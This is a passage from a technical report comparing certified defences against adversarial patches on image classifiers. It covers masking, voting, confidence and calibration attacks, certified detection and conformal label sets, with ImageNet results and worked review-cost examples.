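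On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, CostCert proved that the true label stays in the top five for 66.4% of pictures. The figure was 62.2% for PatchGuard with the same transformer, and 52.1% for separate comparisons without its window rule. For a single label, CostCert does no better than the finer test described above, because only one rival label needs to overtake the true one. CostCert's advantage grows with the size of the patch. At 96 pixels, or 18% of the picture, PatchGuard certified no pictures for the top five or ten, while CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on the dataset and on k.

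### Hiding the patch with a mask

Small receptive fields and narrow bands both prevent the classifier from seeing the image as a whole. PatchCleanser instead shows the classifier almost the entire image, with one or two regions masked. The designer chooses the masks so that wherever a patch within the size limit appears, at least one mask covers it completely.

For example, masks 64 pixels wide that start at most 33 pixels apart cover every possible 32-pixel patch. A picture 224 pixels wide needs six masks in each direction, or 36 in total. Smaller masks can also work if they are placed closer together, but more of them are needed.

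One of these masks is sure to hide the patch, but the defence doesn't know which one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe how this family of methods finds the right label:

1. Classify the picture without a mask, and then with each mask in turn.
2. If no mask changes the label, return that label.
3. If a mask does change it, keep that mask in place and add every other mask in turn. Return the new label if it survives all of them.
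4. If no changed label survives, return the label of the unmasked picture.

The certificate comes from a test on the clean picture. If the classifier gives the right label y under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, the procedure returns y for every patched version of that picture.

To prove this, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The patched and clean pictures differ only in the pixels that M hides, so they are identical once M is applied. The classifier therefore predicts y, and still predicts y when any second mask is added.

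Now suppose some other mask produces a wrong label. When the defence applies M as the second mask, M hides the patch and the label goes back to y, so step 3 never returns a wrong label. If the patch fools the classifier on the unmasked picture, M changes the label to y, and the label stays y under every second mask, so step 3 returns y. If the patch doesn't fool the classifier, the unmasked label is already y, and step 2, 3 or 4 returns y.

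The proof uses no property of the network, so PatchCleanser works with any classifier. However, it needs many forward passes (complete predictions by the network). With 36 masks, certifying a picture takes 666 passes, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs. Classifying a picture takes 37 passes if no mask changes its label, and each mask that does change it adds at most 35 more.

The test is also hard to pass, because the classifier must be right wherever the two masks are placed. Masks 64 pixels wide can together hide 16% of the picture. Training with Cutout prepares the network for this loss. The later method PatchCURE reduces the computation by using small receptive fields as well as masks. It runs the first layers only once and masks their features instead of the pixels.

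None of these masking methods can certify the top k labels, because the proof requires the classifier to rank the true label first under every pair of masks.

### One round of masks instead of two

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the second round. It places the masks so densely that several of them cover any possible patch. That number, k, is six in most of the paper's tests. The defence classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

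The "exactly k" rule relies on a successful patch fooling the classifier whenever the patch is visible. The classifier outputs "banana" for the six masks that hide the patch and "toaster" for all the others, so the label that appears six times is the right one.

The attacker can influence how often "banana" appears. In the main setting for 32-pixel patches, the masks are 48 pixels wide and the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them. Six masks cover the whole patch, so their predictions are safe, but the patch is at least partly visible in the other 1,170. An attacker could design a patch that makes the classifier predict "banana" for one of those 1,170 and "toaster" for the rest. "Banana" then appears seven times and "toaster" 1,169 times. No class appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the most common label, "toaster".

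Such a patch may be hard to make for a real network, but a certificate has to rule out every possible patch. The paper's four theorems are about how many masks are needed and where to put them, and none proves that the rule returns the right label. They guarantee that at least k masks cover the patch, but the rule needs exactly k.

A different rule for counting the same predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose the six masks covering one spot give "banana", the six covering another spot give "toaster", and the rest give "mug". The image could be a banana with a patch at the first spot or a toaster with a patch at the second. The labels are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these labels can be right in both. PatchCleanser's second round provides the missing information by testing whether a label stays the same when another mask hides the suspected patch.

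Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Without a proof of the recovery rule, the 13.4-point gain is a claim and not an established guarantee. Requiring the right label under every single mask is a weaker condition than requiring it under every pair, and more pictures will naturally meet it. (The weaker condition is enough to guarantee that a patch which changes the label will set off an alarm.)

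Two other results in the paper deserve caution. Clean accuracy rose from 82.0% with k = 1 to 84.5% with k = 6. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to fewer masks, but by their own formula a larger k requires more masks. A more likely explanation is that with k = 1, a single wrong prediction can override all the others. The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 62% with 120-pixel masks but 66.8% against 130-pixel patches, even though those patches need larger masks.

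CertMask also saves less computation than its scaling suggests. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, rather than to its square as in PatchCleanser, but CertMask uses many more masks. It needs 1,176 passes, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 666.

### When the picture already has a patch

The certificates described so far apply to a clean test image and guarantee that the defence will still return the same label if someone adds a patch. A deployed system receives an image that may already contain a patch, and its operator wants to know whether the label for that image is safe to act on.

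An operator can run PatchCleanser's two-mask test on a picture as it arrives, using the unmasked label in place of the unknown true one. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can never certify a picture in which a patch has changed the classifier's label, if the clean original would have passed the test. A mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the unmasked one, so the test fails. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for such a picture, but the operator cannot tell from the test that the label is guaranteed.

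The voting methods do not have this problem. Suppose "banana" leads by 110 votes on a picture that may already have a 32-pixel square patch on it. Restoring the original pixels would change only that square, and changing one 32-pixel square cannot overcome a lead of more than 100 votes. The method would therefore also have labeled the clean original "banana". But these methods make more mistakes on clean pictures, so the label they guarantee is wrong more often.

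MRCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps the masks and uses more of them. Its certificate must hold for any further change to one square of the picture. If the picture already has a patch, such a change can produce a picture with two patches, which may need two masks to hide them. The method therefore treats apparently clean and apparently patched pictures differently:

- If the unmasked label survives every pair of masks, MRCert returns it. It also issues a certificate if the label survives every set of three.
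- If that fails, it looks for a mask whose label survives any two further masks, and returns that label. It also issues a certificate if the label survives any three further masks.
- If both fail, it makes a best guess without a certificate.

The guarantee is stronger for a clean picture that keeps its label under any four masks. MRCert then returns the original label and issues a certificate for every patched version of the picture.

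Zhou and colleagues tested this by attacking 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the picture. The undefended network classified 14.6% of them correctly. Of the 427 pictures it misclassified, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, or about 150, and PatchCURE did so for none, as the proof predicts. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network misclassified every picture, and MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of them.

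PatchCURE nevertheless labelled more of the patched pictures correctly than MRCert did, by 67.6% to 62.4% for the smaller patches and 62.2% to 49.0% for the larger ones. MRCert therefore gives up some correct labels to certify others. It suits a system that acts automatically on certified labels and sends the rest to a person.

The 35.1% describes one attack, and a different one might leave MRCert with fewer certificates to issue. The four-mask test gives a figure that holds for any single patch of the stated size. Of all the clean ImageNet pictures, 38.7% passed it for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel ones. (The first figure is higher than 35.1% because it covers all pictures, whereas the 35.1% leaves out those that the patch failed to affect.)

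The extra masks require more computation and reduce accuracy. A set of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four. Using nine masks reduces this to 255, but each mask must then be 96 pixels wide to cover every 32-pixel patch, and four of them can hide 73% of the picture. Zhou and colleagues report that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

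### Clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table compares the methods on ImageNet. Lyu and colleagues give the figures for clipped BagNet, derandomised smoothing, the original PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and CertMask. The figures for Smoothed ViT, PatchCURE and MRCert come from the MRCert paper by Zhou and colleagues, and those for PatchGuard with a transformer from the CostCert paper by Zhou and colleagues. A dash means these papers give no figure for that patch size. Clean accuracy is for the setting that defends against 2% patches.

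| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing with ResNet | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Smoothed ViT | 69.3% | – | 38.3% | – |
| PatchGuard with bands and a transformer | 68.9% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
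| MRCert | 81.3% | – | 39.5% | – |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | – | 53.4% | – |
| PatchCleanser with a transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask with a transformer (claimed) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

The methods use different networks and training, so gaps of a few points mean little, but larger gaps are informative. Smoothed ViT takes the same kind of vote as derandomised smoothing, yet its certified accuracy is almost three times as high. Since the argument about votes has not changed, most of that improvement must come from a network that classifies narrow bands better.

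Masking preserves clean accuracy best. PatchCleanser's accuracy is within a point of the 84.8% that Lyu and colleagues report for the undefended transformer, whereas the voting methods lose about 15 points. They lose more because they classify the object from a band covering 8% of the picture, while PatchCleanser's network uses nearly all of it.

Of the methods in the table with a complete proof, PatchCleanser has the highest certified accuracy. With 2% patches, it can certify about 74% of the ImageNet pictures it classifies correctly, compared with 48% for the original PatchGuard. It still misclassifies or cannot certify more than a third of all ImageNet pictures. On the ten easy classes of ImageNette, its certified accuracy against 2% patches is 96.4%, so results on ImageNette are a poor guide to tasks with many similar classes.

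### A protected label without a probability

All these proofs show that the label will stay the same, which is robustness, but not how likely the label is to be right. A classifier can give the same wrong label under every pair of masks, for instance because of a misleading background. Testers can leave such pictures out of certified accuracy because they know the true labels, but an operator does not. Even MRCert's certificate guarantees only that the label matches the one the method would have returned for the clean original.

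Voting methods count the votes for each label. Zhou, Wang and colleagues call this count the label's "vote confidence" and use it to rank the labels, but a label's share of the votes may differ from the probability that it is correct. If 150 of 224 votes for a photograph go to banana, the vote share is 67%, but labels with that share might be correct 60% of the time or 97%. The votes are far from independent, because neighbouring 19-pixel bands share 18 of their columns. A designer can calibrate vote share like any other confidence score, by measuring how often labels with each share are correct on held-out pictures and fitting a curve.

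That curve would describe clean pictures, and a patch can change a picture's confidence without changing its label. Suppose labels with 150 votes are right 95% of the time and labels with 100 votes are right 70% of the time. In the photograph that passed the test, a patch can reduce banana's votes from 150 to 100. The label provably stays the same, but the confidence drops from 95% to 70%. If the system refers everything below 80% to a person, an attacker can still overload the reviewers with cases.

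The opposite change is more dangerous. If the classifier mislabels a clean photograph as "toaster" with 100 votes, a patch can raise the count to 150. The confidence in the wrong label then rises from 70% to 95%, so the photograph no longer goes to a person. The certificate covers only the label, so preventing this would take a separate proof about the confidence.

PatchCleanser returns a label that survived a series of checks, without even a vote share. A designer could report the softmax probability from the picture with the successful mask. But a temperature fitted to ordinary pictures may not suit that probability, because part of the picture is hidden and the defence chose the mask based on the labels it produced. The designer would need to run the whole defence on held-out pictures, both clean and patched, and compare the reported confidence with how often the returned label is right.

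## Deciding when to abstain or return several labels

A system should pass an input to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors are and how much work reviews take. But a threshold helps little when a sticker makes the classifier more confident in a wrong label than in the right one. Some systems therefore use a different signal, raise an alert, or return several labels.

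### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a wrong label costs $50 and a review by a person costs $10. If confidence p is calibrated, acting on the label has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p) dollars. This is less than the cost of a review when p is above 80%. In general,

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 4% of cases wrong, a review costs $10 + 0.04 × $50 = $12 on average, and the threshold drops to 76%.

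When some errors cost more than others, each label needs its own confidence threshold. On a medical scan, a missed disease might cost $1,000, a false alarm $50 and a review $20. If the probability of disease is p, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 1,000p and answering "diseased" has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p). The system should answer "healthy" when p is below 2%, answer "diseased" when p is above 60%, and refer the scan to a person for values in between. It would therefore refer a scan when it is 97% confident in "healthy", but would answer "diseased" with only 65% confidence.

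These rules fail when confidence is wrong for a particular group of inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs have stickers, and a classifier mislabels 90 of those 100 with 98% confidence. At the first set of costs, the threshold rule puts the expected cost of these 90 answers at $90, but they actually cost $4,500. Raising the threshold above 98% would send them for review, but if 4,000 clean photographs have confidences between 80% and 98%, reviewing those too would cost $40,000.

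A separate detector could do better if it raised few false alarms. Reviewing all 100 stickered photographs costs $1,000, which leaves $3,500 of the savings to spend on false alarms. The detector therefore saves money overall if it flags fewer than 350 of the 9,900 clean photographs, or about 3.5%, assuming the classifier labeled those correctly.

### Attacks on the confidence alone

An attacker can also defeat a confidence threshold without changing any predicted labels. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to raise or lower only the confidence. Their most damaging version raises confidence when the label is wrong and lowers it when the label is right. In theory, this can raise ECE to as much as 1 − q/K for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, because every wrong label would have 100% confidence and every right one only 1/K.

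The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a Vision Transformer with 93.5%. The attacks used only the classifiers' outputs.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, average confidence | Transformer, ECE | Transformer, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.064 | 88.2% |
| Lower confidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.572 | 40.4% |
| Raise confidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.043 | 97.4% |
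| Raise it on errors, lower it on right answers | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.616 | 43.1% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.549 | 47.1% |

Raising confidence improved the transformer's ECE because the transformer had been underconfident. An operator who monitored only ECE would see an improvement while wrong labels moved above the threshold.

It is easier to overload reviewers by lowering a classifier's confidence than to get errors past them by raising it. Starting from about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

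Standard attack detectors often missed these changes. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but did little better than chance on images with raised confidence (0.52). Averaging the transformer with a ResNet-50 helped only partly. An attack fitted to the transformer alone still lowered the pair's average confidence from 92% to 71%. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, which rose only to 0.091, so accuracy must also have fallen, to 80% at most.

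Obadinma and Zhu's group designed one of the strongest defences, a correction that moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range. It relies on the classifier usually being right and raises the confidence of wrong labels as readily as correct ones, so it is a poor choice for a system that uses low confidence to find its mistakes.

Certified calibration aims to limit the damage from any attack of a given size. It uses a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many noisy copies of the input, so a small change to the input can change the average by only a limited amount. According to Obadinma and colleagues, Emde and colleagues (2023) extended earlier guarantees on the confidence of a single prediction to worst-case bounds on calibration error.

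All this work concerns small changes to the whole image, but the voting defences in the previous section allow a similar calculation for patches. A 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 bands, so it can change a label's vote share by at most 22 percentage points. Suppose a defence labels 90 photographs correctly with a vote share of 90% each and 10 incorrectly with a vote share of 60% each. If the vote share is used as the confidence, ECE is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15. Patches that lower the share on every correct answer and raise it on every incorrect one can increase ECE to 0.37, the maximum for patches of this size.

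### Blacking out the evidence

A sticker puts most of the evidence for its label in one place, so removing a little evidence there should change the answer. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), turned this idea into a score. Their method starts from an attribution map for the predicted class. Dividing a pixel's attribution Aⱼ by its value xⱼ shows roughly how sensitive the class's score is to that pixel. The method blacks out pixels at random and chooses pixel j with probability

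Pⱼ = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ / xₖ|.

It makes many altered copies in this way, classifies them, and reports the share that keep the original label. If 170 of 200 copies are still labeled "banana", the score is 85%.

In one of their examples, a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, kept its label after they masked the 4% of pixels with the highest attribution. When they added a banana patch, the classifier labeled the photograph "banana", but it labeled many of the altered copies "yawl". An earlier paper by the same group, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019), argues that physical attacks are easier to detect this way because they have to be local, which concentrates the attribution.

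Jha and colleagues tested patches on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Most patched pictures got low confidence scores, but they show this only in plots and give no error rates at any threshold. They report more precise results for unfamiliar images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits scored above 0.85, as did 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of letter pictures. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore send 30% of ordinary digits to a person and still accept about a fifth of the clothing pictures.

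*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends the score as a runtime check and states that its values correspond to probabilities. These are probabilities that the label stays the same when parts of the image are blacked out, not that the label is correct. A classifier that relies on the background may give the same wrong label for every blacked-out copy, while a correct diagnosis based on one small lesion may change in all of them. A designer would therefore have to calibrate the score on held-out images, like any other score. The paper also says that the attributions themselves need to be justified.

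Jha and colleagues did not test an attack designed against their score, and nobody seems to have tested one since. They argue that fooling both a model and its confidence score is harder than fooling the model alone, but it may not be much harder. While searching for a patch, an attacker could black out random pixels of each candidate and keep only patterns that still work, such as several small toasters instead of one. The score is also weak against a mostly black sticker, because blacking out pixels that are already black changes nothing.

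### Comparing features with training examples

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduces deep nearest neighbours, a method that checks at every layer whether the training data support a prediction. At each layer, it finds the 75 training examples whose features are closest to those of the input. For each possible label, it then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. A high count means that the training data only weakly support that label.

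The method compares this count with the counts for held-out examples and their true labels. Suppose an input to a four-layer network has 300 neighbours, 240 of which are not toasters. If only 15 of 750 held-out examples had a count of 240 or more, "toaster" gets a value of 15/750, or 2%. The method predicts the label with the highest value, and that value is the prediction's credibility.

This barely changed accuracy on clean images, and credibility was lower than softmax confidence on unfamiliar ones. When a network trained on digits received letters, credibility averaged 6% and softmax confidence 33%. When a network trained on house numbers received photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15% and 52%.

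Credibility measures how typical the support for a label is, not the probability that the label is right, although Papernot and McDaniel call it well calibrated. Most correct answers are less typical than the best-supported ones. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) reports a replication on handwritten digits with 98.8% accuracy and an average credibility of 66%. Someone who read credibility as confidence would find the classifier badly underconfident.

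Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack that altered an image until its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They regarded many of the successes as harmless because people found the altered digits ambiguous too.

Sitawarin and Wagner then found a stronger attack. The defence counts only the 75 nearest training examples, and this hard cutoff masks the gradient. Their attack replaces the cutoff with a smooth curve that gives closer examples more weight, and applies it at all layers together. With changes of up to 20% of the brightness range per pixel, accuracy on handwritten digits was 88.9% under the earlier attack and 17.4% under theirs. *ASK* (2021) later proposed an attack meant to work even when the attacker doesn't know which layers the defence uses or how many neighbours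 it counts.

Credibility did not reliably expose the new attack. In the version with a fixed limit on the total change, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the altered images had an average credibility of 38%. Catching even a typical altered image would take a threshold of about 38%, which could also reject up to about 38% of clean images because of how the method calculates credibility.

None of these tests used patches. A patch that changes the late-layer features but few of the early ones might produce conflicting neighbours and low credibility. A designer would have to check this with a patch optimised by Sitawarin and Wagner's method.

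### An alert that a patch cannot avoid

A detector trained to recognise known patches has the same weakness as these scores, because an attacker can look for a patch that it misses. Certified detection relies on a proof instead. It uses the sets of masks described in the previous section, which are chosen so that at least one mask covers the patch, wherever it is, if it is no larger than the permitted size. The simplest rule raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture.

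The proof covers every clean picture that keeps its true label under each single mask. If a patch gives such a picture a wrong label, the mask that hides the patch restores the true one. The two labels differ, so the system raises an alert. Recovering the right label requires agreement under every pair of masks. Certified detection can therefore cover more pictures, and it needs only one prediction per mask.

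The simple rule gives no guarantee for a picture that gets even one wrong label under a mask. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a banana "toaster" when a mask hides the stem. An attacker who puts a toaster patch over the stem can then get the whole picture and every masked copy labeled "toaster", so the rule raises no alert.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a method that uses confidence to close part of this gap. HiCert also raises an alert if any masked copy gets the same label as the whole picture but with confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean picture if every masked copy that gets a wrong label has confidence below τ.

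In the example, suppose the clean copy with the stem masked is labelled "toaster" with 60% confidence, and τ is 0.8. After the attack, the mask over the stem also hides the patch, so that copy is unchanged. Its confidence is still below τ, and HiCert raises an alert. More generally, the copy whose mask hides the patch can have the true label, a different wrong label from the patched picture, or the same wrong label. HiCert raises an alert in the first two cases because the labels disagree, and in the third because the copy's confidence is low.

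The table shows ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches and a transformer with 82.5% clean accuracy. PatchGuard++, an earlier method, ignores disagreement from masked copies with low confidence. The last two columns apply the earlier costs of $10 per review and $50 per error to the shares that Zhou and colleagues report. The worst cost for a patched picture assumes that every uncertified picture becomes an error without an alert.

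| Method | Certified accuracy | Alerts on correctly classified clean pictures | Right, certified and no alert | Cost per clean picture | Worst cost per patched picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0% | – | $8.8 | $50.0 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% | $7.9 | $25.4 |
| Simple rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | $5.7 | $22.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | $5.3 | $17.4 |
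| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | $6.2 | $12.5 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | $8.7 | $11.0 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points. However, at the setting that achieves this, τ = 0.9, HiCert also raises an alert on 83.4% of the clean pictures that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is a misleading measure for a detector because it counts these pictures as successes, so a system that raised an alert on every picture would have no gap. The share of pictures that are classified correctly, certified and free of alerts is a more useful measure, and the simple rule has the highest share in the table.

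HiCert is still worth considering at a lower threshold of τ = 0.5. It then costs less than the simple rule on both clean and patched pictures, because many of its alerts fall on pictures the classifier gets wrong anyway. Raising τ to 0.8 lowers the cost only if patches are on more than about 15% of pictures, or if errors cost much more than $50. An ordinary confidence threshold would also catch some of the mistakes on clean pictures, and the results don't show how much HiCert adds beyond that.

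Most of the images that HiCert could not certify even at τ = 0.9 showed either two objects from different classes or one object whose apparent class changed when a mask hid part of it. A banana beside a real toaster is therefore hard for the detector as well as for a classifier that must choose one label. Certified detection also does not prevent false alarms, so anyone with a sticker can still send reviewers more images than they can check.

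### Sets of labels with a guaranteed coverage

A reviewer who receives an alert learns that something may be wrong but gets no suggested answer. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 80% or 95%. Credibility in deep nearest neighbours comes from the same theory.

The designer first needs a score that is high when a label fits badly. A simple choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives label y for picture x. The designer calculates this score for the true label of each of n held-out pictures and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The set for a new picture contains every label with a score of at most q.

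With nine held-out photographs, the scores might be

0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90.

For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60 and the set contains every label with a probability of at least 40%. The plain banana photograph, with 93.6% for banana, gets the set {banana}. A photograph with 55% for banana and 42% for toaster gets {banana, toaster}. If the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, the set is empty, and the system should pass the photograph to a person.

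If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine others, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% probability of being among the eight lowest, and so no higher than q. Ties can only increase the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets are then larger than necessary.

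A patch breaks the assumption that the new photograph resembles the held-out ones. For the stickered banana photograph, the classifier gives banana only 1.8%, a score of 0.98, and toaster 98.2%. The resulting set is {toaster}, which is wrong but looks as certain as possible because it has only one label. Adding stickered photographs to the held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all pictures. If 5% of pictures have stickers, 90% coverage overall can mean about 95% coverage on clean pictures and none on stickered ones.

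Robust versions of conformal prediction mostly assume small changes to the whole input. If such a change can move any score by at most 0.1, for example, the designer can add 0.1 to q and keep the coverage. This adjustment doesn't help with patches, because a patch can move a score almost from 0 to 1, and adding that much to q would put every label in every set.

### A version for patches

Masks offer a way to avoid this problem. We derived the method below from the masking argument for this report. It is not a published result, and we have not tested it experimentally.

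The designer chooses masks that cover every permitted patch. For each held-out picture x with true label y, the score is now the worst one over all the masked copies:

S(x, y) = max over masks M of s(M(x), y).

The designer finds q from these worst scores in the usual way. For a new picture x′, which may have a patch, the system calculates a set for each masked copy and returns the union:

set(x′) = every label y with s(M(x′), y) ≤ q for at least one mask M.

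To see why this keeps its coverage, let x be the new picture before anyone added a patch, and let M* be a mask that hides the patch. M*(x′) and M*(x) are identical, so the true label y has the same score in both. That score is at most S(x, y), the highest score over all masks. The clean picture comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so S(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. When S(x, y) ≤ q, the set for M* contains the true label, and so does the union.

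The attacker may know the classifier, the masks and q, and may choose the patch after seeing the picture. But the coverage is an average over all pictures, so an attacker who picks only the hardest ones could push the coverage on those well below 1 − α.

With the nine photographs, the worst masked scores might be as follows.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
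| Ordinary score | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Worst masked score | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The eighth lowest is now 0.85, so a label enters the set if it gets a probability of at least 15% in any masked copy. For the stickered photograph, the copies with a visible sticker add "toaster", and the copy whose mask hides the sticker adds "banana", with a probability of about 94%. The set is {banana, toaster}, so the reviewer gets the right label and a warning about the wrong one.

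The sets grow because the worst score over all masks is at least as high as the score under any one mask, which tends to raise q, and because the union collects labels from every copy. This also happens with clean pictures. If a mask hides most of a banana and the classifier gives 45% to mug, 30% to banana and 25% to toaster, all three labels enter the set. An attacker can also add labels. At a limit of 15%, one copy can contribute at most six labels, so 36 copies could in principle contribute 216.

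Training the classifier on pictures with hidden regions, as Cutout does, should keep the worst scores low. Denser masks can also reduce the number of labels returned. If at least k masks hide each permitted patch, the true label appears in at least k of the sets whenever S(x, y) is at most q, so the system can drop every label that appears in fewer than k sets. However, more masks can raise the worst scores, so the best number has to be found by experiment.

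A designer can have the system act only when a set contains a single label, and otherwise abstain and send the picture to a person. Whatever the patch, the system then acts on a wrong label for at most a share α of all pictures. With 95% coverage and the earlier costs, errors cost at most $2.50 per picture on average, so the system is sure to be cheaper than reviewing everything if it sends fewer than 75% of pictures to a person. At exactly 75%, though, up to a fifth of the labels it acts on could be wrong, because all the permitted errors might fall among the quarter of pictures it answers.
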